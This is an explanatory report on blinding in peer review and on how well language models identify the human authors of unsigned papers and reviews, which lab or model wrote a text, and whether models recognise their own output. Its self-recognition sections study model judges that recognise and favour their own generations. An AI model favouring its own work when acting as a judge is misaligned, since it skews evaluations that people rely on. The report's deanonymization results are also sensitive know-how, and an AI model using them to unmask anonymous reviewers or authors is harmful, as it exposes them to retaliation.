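Medical researchers have measured leaks for decades by asking patients whether they think they got the real treatment or the placebo. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, introduced one of the standard measures. For each group of patients, Bang's index is

index = share who guess right − share who guess wrong

Patients who answer "don't know" count in the total but not in the share of right guesses or the share of wrong guesses. The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equally common, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong.

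The index has a simple connection to surviving bias. Suppose that evaluators act on firm guesses, and that those who answer "don't know" treat the two sources as equally likely. Write B₁ for the index among papers from the favoured source and B₂ for the index among the rest. The average belief that the source is favoured is then (1 + B₁)/2 for the first group and (1 − B₂)/2 for the second. The difference between them is the surviving share:

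surviving share = (B₁ + B₂) / 2

This can be applied to a 2023 American trial in which cardiologists assessed initial readings of heart ultrasounds without being told whether an AI system or a human sonographer had made them. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) list the guesses in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*. For the AI's readings, the cardiologists guessed right 557 times, guessed wrong 427 times and answered "don't know" 756 times. For the sonographers' readings, the numbers were 573, 418 and 764. The blinding indices are 0.07 and 0.09, so about 8% of any bias for or against AI would have survived.

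Looking at only one group can be badly misleading. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also discuss, nearly all the patients thought they had received real acupuncture. All 42 who did receive it thought so, giving an index of 1, which on its own would suggest that the blinding failed completely. Of the 21 who received the sham treatment, 19 also thought it was real, giving an index of −0.81. Because the two groups' beliefs were so similar, the surviving share is only about 10%. Likewise, a reviewer who assumes that every paper comes from a famous laboratory will be right about all the famous ones but won't favour them over the others.

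Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, therefore recommend comparing how often the two groups guess a given treatment. If we split the "don't know" answers evenly, their index equals the average of Bang's two indices, which is the share of bias that survives when guesses are firm.

Petroff and colleagues would rather not allow "don't know" as an answer, because its frequency depends on who is asking. In a heart-rhythm trial, 29% of patients gave that answer at one site and 72% at another. How researchers handle these answers can matter more than the guesses. If 15 people in each group of 100 guess right and the other 85 don't know, their proposed index is 0.15 when the uncertain answers are split evenly between right and wrong, and 1 when they are left out. Leaving them out is like judging PLDI's blinding by the share of guesses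 that were right (74%) rather than the share of reviews that identified an author (19%).

The number of possible answers is a bigger problem for peer review. Bang's index subtracts wrong guesses from right ones because someone choosing at random between two treatments will be right half the time, but a reviewer who names an author at random will almost never be right. At PLDI, 19% of reviews had a right guess and 7% a wrong one, so applying the index without accounting for this difference gives 0.12. At Cosyne, reviewers guessed in 37% of blind reviews (15% right and 22% wrong), which gives −0.07. Both results would count as random guessing under the cutoff of 0.2 that *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* (2018) used to classify acupuncture trials, even though reviewers picking at random from hundreds of laboratories would not be right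 this often.

To use the index properly, a conference would have to ask a question with two answers, such as whether the paper comes from a top-20 institution. A reviewer who attributes the paper to the wrong famous laboratory would then count as right, which is appropriate if the bias favors fame. The two groups should also be about equal in size, because Bang's index wasn't designed for unequal ones. The 0.2 cutoff is only a convention. With firm guesses, an index of 0.2 in both groups leaves a fifth of the bias, which could matter if the bias is large.

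The timing of the question also affects the answers. Patients who feel better may conclude that they got the real treatment, so Petroff and colleagues advise asking them to guess before the treatment has had time to work. A reviewer who admires a paper may conclude that somebody famous wrote it. A conference could ask reviewers to guess the author before they score the paper, but the question might make them think about the author when they otherwise wouldn't.

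### What changes when authors respond

All of this treats the papers as fixed. Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, analyse what happens when authors decide how hard to work knowing how evaluators will judge them. In their model, the evaluator sees an imperfect signal of a project's quality and can't commit in advance to a standard, but can choose at the start whether to see the author's ability.

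An evaluator who knows the author's identity ends up too lenient with able authors and too strict with less able ones, compared with a standard that balances selecting good papers against encouraging authors to write them. This can happen without prejudice, because it is reasonable to give a strong author the benefit of the doubt when the evidence of a paper's quality is unclear. But authors who expect to be accepted anyway have little reason to improve their papers, and neither do authors who expect to be rejected. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard and often gives better incentives, but it ignores useful information.

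Taylor and Yildirim find that the evaluator prefers blind review when most authors are able, when acceptance is worth a lot to them, or when the signal of quality is precise. In the opposite conditions, the evaluator prefers to know who the author is. The last condition fits the calculation with b and c, since a name adds less information when the text already reveals quality. On that condition alone, showing names should have helped at Cosyne, where short summaries revealed less about quality, but it brought no detectable benefit. This result doesn't test the whole theory, because the experiment didn't measure how hard authors worked.

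In *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, Droege (2019) uses the example of auditions to study an evaluator who is biased against one group. A blind audition hides both the applicant's gender and their ability. Above a certain level of bias, the evaluator prefers the blind audition because it gives only highly able applicants a strong incentive to work. Highly able women also prefer the blind audition.

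Both theories compare full information with none. If evaluators recognize mainly famous authors, as in the example where 44% of the bias survived, those authors can still expect lenient treatment and have less reason to improve their work. Unknown authors would know that an unrecognized paper seems to be by someone unknown, so they would still be somewhat discouraged.

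## Can language models name the human author of an unsigned text?

Programs could identify who wrote a research paper long before today's language models. Desai and colleagues cite 2003 work in which Hill and Provost identified authors 40–45% of the time using only a paper's citations. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2022), Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues trained a neural network on papers from arXiv, a public archive for physics, mathematics and computer science. The network used a paper's text and the number of times each surname appeared in its reference list to select from 2,070 authors who had each posted at least 100 papers. It correctly named an author of 73% of the test papers.

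| What the network saw | Papers attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| First 512 words | 49.7% |
| Reference list | 54.3% |
| Reference list without self-citations | 43.3% |
| First 512 words and reference list | 60.5% |
| Full text | 70.0% |
| Full text and reference list | 73.4% |

The first 512 words, mostly the abstract and introduction, were enough to attribute half of the papers. For the 2,070 authors, the surnames in the reference list were enough to attribute 43% of papers without self-citations and 54% with them. Bauersfeld and colleagues say in their introduction that self-citations add up to 25 percentage points, but these results show a gain of 11. They probably reported the relative change by mistake, since 54 is about 25% more than 43.

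This task was easier than identifying the author of a real submission. The true author was always among the candidates, and every candidate had published many papers. The researchers also split the papers at random, so the network could learn from an author's later papers before identifying the author of an earlier one. However, adding candidates reduced accuracy surprisingly little. With only 25 papers per author, accuracy fell from 62.5% with 226 candidates to 56.4% with 5,292.

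A curious reviewer was unlikely to try this in 2022, since training the best version took 11 days.

### One text and no list of names

A current language model needs no special training to identify who wrote an unsigned text. Desai and colleagues gave models one unsigned text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the author's writing.

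The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML in 2020. Hal Daumé III, who had co-chaired that year's programme, ran this test alone and didn't show the reviews to the rest of the team. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public, so no model could have memorized who wrote them.

For another test, the team took 120 papers on language technology that appeared online in late October 2026. They removed the authors' names, affiliations, acknowledgements and reference lists but left the citations in the text. They counted an answer as correct if it named any of the paper's authors.

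| Model | Reviewer named, ICML 2020 reviews | Author named, new papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 7.6% |

For the ICML reviews, answers with an abbreviated first name or a missing middle name counted as correct. Requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's result only slightly, to 50.2%.

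Fable 5.2 may have memorized the papers, because Anthropic released it a few weeks after they appeared. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but such dates generally don't cover the later stages of training. Opus 5.5 can't have seen the papers, since it came out in September, before they appeared, and it still named an author of 35% of them.

At the three conferences in 2016, human reviewers correctly named an author in 17% of reviews. That figure is only roughly comparable to Fable 5.2's 46%, because the reviewers judged different papers and could leave the question blank. The 120 new papers were also all public preprints, so anybody could have found their authors with a search engine. A model creates a new risk mainly for papers that aren't online. Their authors may be less active researchers, whom the model would recognize less often.

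Self-citations helped identify authors here too. Fable 5.2 named an author for 72% of the papers that cited their authors' own work, compared with 42% of the rest, although the first group had only 18 papers.

### Which authors the models recognize

To find out whom the models could identify, Desai and colleagues gave them only people's names and asked them to rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0.

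How often Fable 5.2 recognized an ICML reviewer's reviews was only weakly correlated with the number of papers the reviewer had published (0.13) and the number of citations they had (0.11). The correlation was higher, but still only 0.31, with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of text.

Seniority mattered more in a smaller set of reviews that six researchers contributed from their own files. Opus 5.5 identified the author of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23% of those by the other four. With so few researchers, the gap may partly reflect how distinctive those two are rather than their seniority.

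A model would probably fail to name Marta Kovač, who has published little. But if a well-known supervisor had co-written the paper on water mains, the model might name the supervisor, and the reviewer would then know which college the paper came from.

More reasoning can help a model identify authors it knows only slightly. When Fable 5.2 was asked for the username behind a Reddit comment, raising its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved its accuracy by 36 points for accounts it rated a little familiar, though there were only 19 of these. Extra reasoning made almost no difference for very familiar accounts, which it already named about 90% of the time.

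The models also gave a confidence level with each answer. Fable 5.2's confidence was 25% or more for a quarter of its answers on the public texts, which included stories, papers, reviews and Reddit comments. Of those answers, 87% were right, and they made up about four fifths of all its correct answers. So even a cautious reviewer weighing several possible sources would have good reason to believe most of the correct names.

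Models, like human reviewers, guess more accurately when they have fewer candidates to choose from. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 a list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. The model therefore picked the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews whose writer was listed.

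Web access and longer samples of writing can also help. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents with web search a summary of each of 338 Hacker News forum users' posts, without names or direct links. The agents correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names they gave were right. All the users had publicly linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

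### Content or style?

Rewriting the prose can hide an author only from a model that relies on style.

Desai and colleagues tested how well a model could identify authors from the topic alone, using 34 of the new papers that AI-detection software had labelled as human-written. For each paper, Opus 5.5 named one junior and one senior researcher.

| What Opus 5.5 saw | What the researchers asked | Papers with an author named |
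|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

Identification rose from 12% with only a paper's general subject to 53% with its abstract. An abstract describes the exact problem and method in the authors' own sentences, so the increase could come from content or style.

The rise from 53% to 76% is even harder to interpret, because the question changed too. When the model had only keywords or an abstract, the researchers told it they weren't asking who wrote the paper, so it might have named more authors from the abstract if they had asked. These 34 papers were also unusually easy to attribute, since Opus 5.5 named an author of only 35% of the full 120.

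A similar test on published peer reviews shows more clearly that the topic isn't enough to identify the author. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when it saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when it read the review. Many people could have reviewed each paper, so the model needed the reviewer's own opinions or phrasing to tell them apart.

Paraphrasing tests style more directly. The researchers told Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite each text twice, disguising the author's style but keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors.

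| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six researchers | 41% | 16% |
| Public peer reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Research papers | 35% | 31% |

Rewriting protected the six reviewers fairly well, but it hid hardly any research paper authors. A paraphrase keeps a paper's research problem, method, results and dozens of citations. The researchers didn't repeat the test with Fable 5.2, which might recognize more of the rewritten texts.

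Fable 5.2 named an author of 85% of the 34 human-written papers, but of only 13% of the 30 that the detection software labelled as AI-written. This may be because using a model to draft a paper can also change how the problem is framed and what is cited, whereas paraphrasing leaves those choices alone. Or Fable 5.2 may be worse at identifying researchers who rely on AI, even from papers they write themselves. We can't tell which explanation is right from 30 papers with no information about how their authors used AI.

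The models' explanations point mostly to content. Fable 5.2's explanations mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work more often when it named an ICML reviewer correctly, and the format of the review more often when it was wrong. A model's explanation isn't necessarily the cause of its answer, but these explanations are consistent with the paraphrasing results for papers and with what human reviewers say about their own guesses.

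A model can also combine clues from content and style. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the writer of one published review, in which the writer mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and took a specialist's position on economic growth and happiness. According to the model, this left only a few candidates, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax ruled out most of them.

### Are models better at this than people?

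*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* compares how well people and models identify a paper's author. Both saw a paper's title and abstract with five names: the paper's last author and four researchers who worked on similar topics. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, ranked the last author first for 42% of papers. Twenty graduate researchers in machine learning, who each judged five papers, did so for 11%.

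Someone choosing at random would be right 20% of the time, so the people did worse than chance. They did so at every level of the ranking:

| | Right author ranked first | In the top two | In the top three | In the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| People | 11% | 23% | 41% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 62% | 76% | 88% |

Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result. If the 100 judgments were independent, fewer than one in a thousand experiments with random ordering would put the right author in the top two 23 times or fewer. Ignorance can't explain it either, because people who knew nothing about the authors would score about 20%. Either something drew the participants towards the wrong names or there was an error in the scoring. Participants gave each candidate a confidence score rather than a rank, so the way the researchers broke ties might have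 affected the result.

The participants ranked the right author last in 39% of cases. If someone accidentally read the rankings in reverse, the correct figures would be 39%, 59%, 77% and 89%, almost identical to the model's. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but the finding that models are nearly four times as good as people shouldn't be relied on until someone repeats the human test.

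The model's score of 42% doesn't depend on the human score, and it is well above chance across thousands of papers. The score rose to 69% when the four other candidates came from random fields, so the model was partly matching papers to fields. The model read the abstracts in the authors' own words, so the researchers aren't quite right that they excluded stylistic cues.

They also found that junior authors were almost as easy to identify as senior ones. The model narrowed five names to about two on average, and the right name remained in 52% of cases for a paper's least-published author and 54% for its most-published. Familiarity had a large effect in the tests without a list, but it may matter less here because a model that sees the right name doesn't have to recall it, and may need to know very little about a person to judge that the paper fits.

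### When any reviewer can ask a model

Blinding used to work better on reviewers from outside a paper's field, but those reviewers can now use a language model to identify an author whom an expert would have recognized.

The effect on bias depends on how many reviewers ask a model who wrote a paper, and on whose papers the model recognizes. Suppose every reviewer asks, and the model names an author of 46% of papers. If it recognizes famous and unknown authors equally often, about 46% of the bias from prestige survives blinding. Now suppose one paper in five comes from a famous laboratory, and the model recognizes 85% of these papers but only 36% of the others. Its overall rate is still 46%, but 82% of the bias survives if reviewers correctly lower their estimate that a paper is from a famous laboratory when the model can't name an author.

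If only one reviewer in five asks a language model who wrote the paper, and the rest have no idea who the author is, the surviving share falls from 82% to about 16%. So a conference that can't make its papers harder to recognize can still protect blinding by persuading reviewers not to ask.

None of these studies measured how often reviewers ask a model for an author's name, or whether the answer changes their scores. Some reviewers would probably be tempted to ask, since some already search online for the papers they are assigned.

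Double-blind review also hides reviewers from authors, and this protection may be at greater risk. An author who receives a harsh review has a strong motive to find out who wrote it. Many conferences also require authors to review each other's papers, which creates a further weakness. Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested whether a program could match an anonymous review to the reviewer's own submission. They used 298 reviews from a platform where reviewers sign their names, and removed the names. The program ranked the right submission first for 34.6% of reviews, out of a median of 414 candidates in the same research area. With a stronger language model, it did so for 56.4%. Rewriting the texts with AI did not eliminate the problem.

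Losing this anonymity can have serious consequences. Wang and Luo describe a flaw in the reviewing website OpenReview that exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for about 45% of ICLR 2026 submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, harassment, intimidation and bribery of reviewers followed. A reviewer who expects to be recognized may also be less willing to criticize someone influential.

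AI developers could reduce the risk by making their models refuse to name people. Of the models that Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but still for fewer than 2% of texts. Fable 5.2 refused far more often when the researchers used it through a different product, so developers can evidently change the rate.

### What conferences have done

Most of the new conference rules about AI concern whether reviewers may let a model do their work. ICML's *LLM Policy* for 2026 has two sets of rules for reviewers. One bans language models at every stage. The other lets reviewers give a submission to a model that meets privacy requirements, for help understanding the paper but not for judging it. A reviewer who has given a paper to a model could then ask it who wrote the paper. This would break ICML's rule against trying to identify authors, but the conference would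 probably never know.

A trial at another machine learning conference might show whether reviewers ask a model who wrote a submission. In NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, some of the volunteers can consult a model inside the reviewing website, and the organizers log every exchange. The organizers are studying how the model affects the quality of reviews, but the logs would also show any request for an author's name. Reviewers who know about the logs may ask elsewhere.

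Rules on AI editing could affect reviewers' anonymity. ICLR requires reviewers who polish a review with AI to also submit their original version, which the authors don't see, so that the conference can check for improper use of AI. The polishing may help to hide who wrote the review. Among the public reviews in the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 45% of those that the detection software labelled human-written and 24% of those it labelled a mix of human and AI writing.

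Other conferences are keeping double-blind review for 2027. FAccT (2026), which covers fairness and accountability in computing, requires anonymous submissions, as do the *Submission Guidelines* for SPAA, a conference on parallel computing.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, announced double-blind review for 2026 in its *General Information*. For 2027, submissions are public and carry the authors' names (STOC 2027 program committee, 2026, *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*). The committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and it also requires a video in which an author explains the work. This is an argument for holding authors responsible for what they submit, and it would apply even if no model could identify them.

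Showing everyone the names exposes far more authors than the models do. A reviewer who asked Fable 5.2 about all 120 new papers would get no correct name for more than half of them.

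## Can a language model tell which model wrote an unlabelled output?

It should be easier to identify the source of a chatbot's answer than the author of an unsigned review, because only a few dozen widely used models could have written the answer, while thousands of people could have written the review. But several research groups have found that language models write more and more alike, which would make attribution harder. Desai and colleagues therefore collected texts from 34 models and asked five models to name the source of each.

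Eleven companies, or labs, released the 34 models between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model received the same prompts for 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds. After a few refusals, there were 2,542 texts. As in the tests on human authors, the five guessing models read one text at a time and had no outside help.

| Model that guessed | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Right lab, all texts | Right exact model |
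|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5.2 made two mistakes on the 973 texts from the three biggest labs. Sol and DeepSeek did badly because they answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text. Yet Sol is about as good as Opus 5.5 at telling AI prose from human prose, so a model that is good at detecting AI prose can still be poor at identifying its source.

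Even the best models could seldom name the exact model that wrote a text. Fable 5.2 did so for 64% of the texts from the three models that came out before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from 2026 models. It usually named an older model from the same lab. This is probably because a new model's writing has had little time to spread online and into other models' training data.

Writing habits persist from one of a lab's models to the next. Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 95% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Gemini 4 Argon. Both models came out after Opus 5.5, so it must have relied on habits they share with earlier models from the same labs.

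### What gives each lab away

The guessing models had to explain each answer, and the researchers sorted hundreds of thousands of their observations into recurring cues. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon largely agreed on what sets the three biggest labs apart:

| Lab | Content and tone | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedged claims, open admission of gaps in the evidence, aphorisms | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list |
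| Anthropic | Fair treatment of opposing views, dry wit, quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
| Google | Piled-up adjectives, clichés, invented sources and quotes in news articles | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

Some of these cues would be easy to remove. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash, explaining that the style could fit several models but that the mixture of apostrophes was more specific to Gemini. An editor could remove that cue by standardizing the apostrophes. The other cues concern what the writer chose to include, such as conceding a point to opponents in an op-ed before answering them, so hiding them would take a rewrite.

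As with human authors, these explanations may not be what led to the answers. They also describe stories and journalism, so they may not fit a model's answers to technical questions.

### Open-weight models that pass for Claude or GPT

Most of the errors on the other eight labs went in a consistent direction. Fable 5.2 knew the earlier models of Moonshot and Alibaba well, but hardly ever recognized their latest ones:

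| Model | Lab | Release | Right lab named by Fable 5.2 | Usual wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 93% | |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 77% | |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 0% | Claude |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Alibaba | April 2026 | 89% | |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 1% | GPT |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | September 2026 | 0% | GPT |

GLM-5.3, from the lab Zhipu, also passed for Claude, while Grok 4.7 and the two newest MiniMax models passed for GPT.

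The likely cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Desai and colleagues cite an advisory in which US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has reported that Moonshot ran a campaign to collect Claude's outputs between May and July 2026, and K3 came out in July. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so its reports deserve some caution. But Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

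There is a less interesting explanation. A model that doesn't recognize a text may simply answer with a famous name. To check this, the researchers compared the writing styles with Burrows' Delta, a standard measure in stylometry. They counted how often each model used the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. The distance between models A and B is

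Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here n is the number of features, and zᵢ(A) is how many standard deviations A's use of feature i is from the average over all the texts. When the researchers split one model's texts into two random halves, the halves were about 0.2 apart. Apart from Qwen3.8 27B, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest model, while earlier models from those labs were at least 0.27 away. By this measure, the newest models are almost as close to a model from another lab as two halves of one model's texts are to each other.

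The closer a model's style was to Claude's than to GPT's, the more of its texts the guessing models attributed to Claude (a rank correlation of 0.85), so their errors mostly reflect real similarities in style. But except for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, when they mistook an open-weight model for Claude, their explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive habits, so guessing a famous name also plays some part.

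Because of these lookalikes, Fable 5.2's attributions are less reliable than one would expect from the 99.8%. It attributed 587 texts to Anthropic, but only 297 (51%) were Claude's. When it named OpenAI, it was right 39% of the time. Nearly all the texts it wrongly attributed to these two labs came from the eight smaller labs. If the pool had contained only texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, nearly every answer would have been right. How much to trust "Claude wrote this" therefore depends on which models could have written the text.

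### The dispute over self-recognition

Self-recognition is a model's ability to pick out text it wrote. A model that recognized its own work while acting as a judge might favour it. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether models can recognize their own text.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models can recognize their own writing. They showed a model two summaries of a news article, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model, and asked which was its own. GPT-4 chose correctly 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2, a much weaker model, could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than guessing, and it denied writing nearly all of them, including its own. Training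 GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy on pairs above 90%.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They based their test on security questions, such as one asking a customer to name their kindergarten teacher. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them recognize themselves. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

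When asked which of two answers was its own, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. That is well below chance, so GPT-3.5 could evidently tell the answers apart but usually picked the wrong one. The researchers concluded that models pick the answer they judge best, whichever model wrote it. They found the same overall pattern when they asked the models which answer they preferred.

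This could also explain much of the earlier result, since Llama 2 failed to recognize its own summaries when they were shown beside those of stronger models. It doesn't explain all of it, because if GPT-4 had simply picked the better summary as its own, it should have rejected Llama 2's summaries more easily than GPT-3.5's, and it did not.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models to find out why such studies disagree. The models recognised their own writing better in pairs of texts than in single texts, and their scores varied with the kind of text. In the standard test with pairs, a model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points its rating exceeded the other author's on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. Models often scored below 50% against stronger models.

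However, the researchers estimated that 21 of 23 model configurations would score above 50% against a rival with an equal rating, 17 of them clearly. Models therefore use something besides quality. This may not be knowledge of their own style, because the researchers did not control for text length, and a model that writes at length could succeed by always claiming the longer text.

### Recognizing short pieces of code

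Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, did check for length. They had DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 solve small problems in Python. They then showed each model one solution at a time and asked for a yes or no answer on whether it had written that solution. A third of the solutions were its own.

Ordinary accuracy is misleading here, because a model that always answers no is right two thirds of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy:

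balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of its own solutions that the model claims + share of others' solutions that it rejects)

Suppose a model reads 30 solutions, of which it wrote 10. If it answers that it wrote none of them, it gets 20 right, for an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% on its own solutions and 100% on the others, which is 50%, the same as for guessing. Suppose another model claims 9 of its own 10 solutions and 14 of the other 20. It gets 15 right, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its balanced accuracy is the average of 90% and 30%, which is 60%. The second model has the lower ordinary accuracy, even though only its answers depend on who wrote the code.

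Across five models and three sets of problems, balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%. Only two of the 15 results differed from chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Both were from Grok 4 Fast, which in the better one labelled 89% of its own solutions and 72% of other models' solutions as its own. GPT-5 labelled none of the 1,668 solutions it saw as its own. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 38% to 67%, but this mainly reflected how readily each model labelled solutions as its own.

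With two solutions side by side, the scores were much further from 50%, in both directions:

| Model asked to find its own solution | Other author | Pairs in which its own was longer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

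Across all 14 combinations, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its own solution was the longer one. Claude Haiku tended to claim the longer solution both when paired with DeepSeek and when paired with GPT-5, which could explain why it seemed to recognize its own work in the first case but not the second. GPT-5 may have relied on documentation rather than length, since it picked the longer solution only about half the time when both were documented. Always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5% on GPT-5's pairs with Grok, well above GPT-5's own score.

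The 14 combinations share models and problems, so they are weaker evidence for the correlation than 14 independent results would be. But the pattern also appears within 12 of the combinations, where the model picked the longer solution in 59% to 87% of pairs.

Telling a judge the names of the two models didn't reliably help it identify which one wrote each output. In one test, GPT-5.3-Codex was told that one solution was by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and it correctly identified Claude's 7.8% of the time. Opus had almost never documented its code, but the judge attributed the documented solution to Claude. It may have relied on a habit of a different Claude model, Haiku 4.5, which documented 98% of its solutions. Or it may have attributed the more polished solution to the model it considered stronger.

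An evaluator with such a belief can reverse its own bias. If its firm guesses are right 7.8% of the time, the earlier formula, 2a − 1, gives a surviving share of −0.84. A judge that favoured Claude and acted on these guesses would mostly reward Gemini.

A small mistake in the design of such a test can also greatly inflate judges' scores. In an early version of their test, Barkhordar and Thapa listed the authors' names in the same order as the solutions. Most judges scored between 86% and 99% by matching the two lists.

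### Trained classifiers

The code contained clues to its author despite the judges' failures. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters, and it chose the right author in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 97.6% accuracy for classifiers that had to choose between two models. Removing the comments from the code lowered most of the classifiers' accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

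Classifiers do equally well on prose. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 answers from each of five chat models and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Models from the same family were harder to separate. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

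Much of the signal lies in word choice, since accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer. The first word or word fragment alone was enough for about 50% accuracy. But accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so the signal isn't only in the words. In a test with four smaller models, telling them to avoid all formatting reduced accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

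A classifier succeeds because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the models it must tell apart. A judge not trained for the task can use only what its training data happened to include about other models' writing.

### Why a model can know the lab but not itself

The gap between 99.8% on prose and 49% to 58% on code is partly due to which models did the guessing. Apart from GPT-5, the models that judged single solutions were small, fast or fairly old, while Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026.

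Models have quickly become better at identifying which model wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a list of ten candidates and asked which had written a text of about 100 or 500 words. They were right about 10% of the time, no better than chance. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts, so the ten models can't have recognized many of Gemini's texts. A year later, the three best models attributed at least 95% of Google's texts to Google, but Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still answered OpenAI or Anthropic almost every time.

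The texts also differed in length. Half of the stories ran to more than 2,000 words, whereas the solutions to the main set of programming problems averaged between 7 and 20 lines. Short code leaves less room for habits to appear. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the trained classifier identified who wrote the same short solutions.

The wording of the question probably matters as well. A model can name a lab by using what it has read about that lab's earlier models. Recognising its own text requires information about how its own outputs read, but most of its training data is older than those outputs, and the data may not even show that the model exists. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected its own name on the list of candidates because GPT-5 "isn't released yet".

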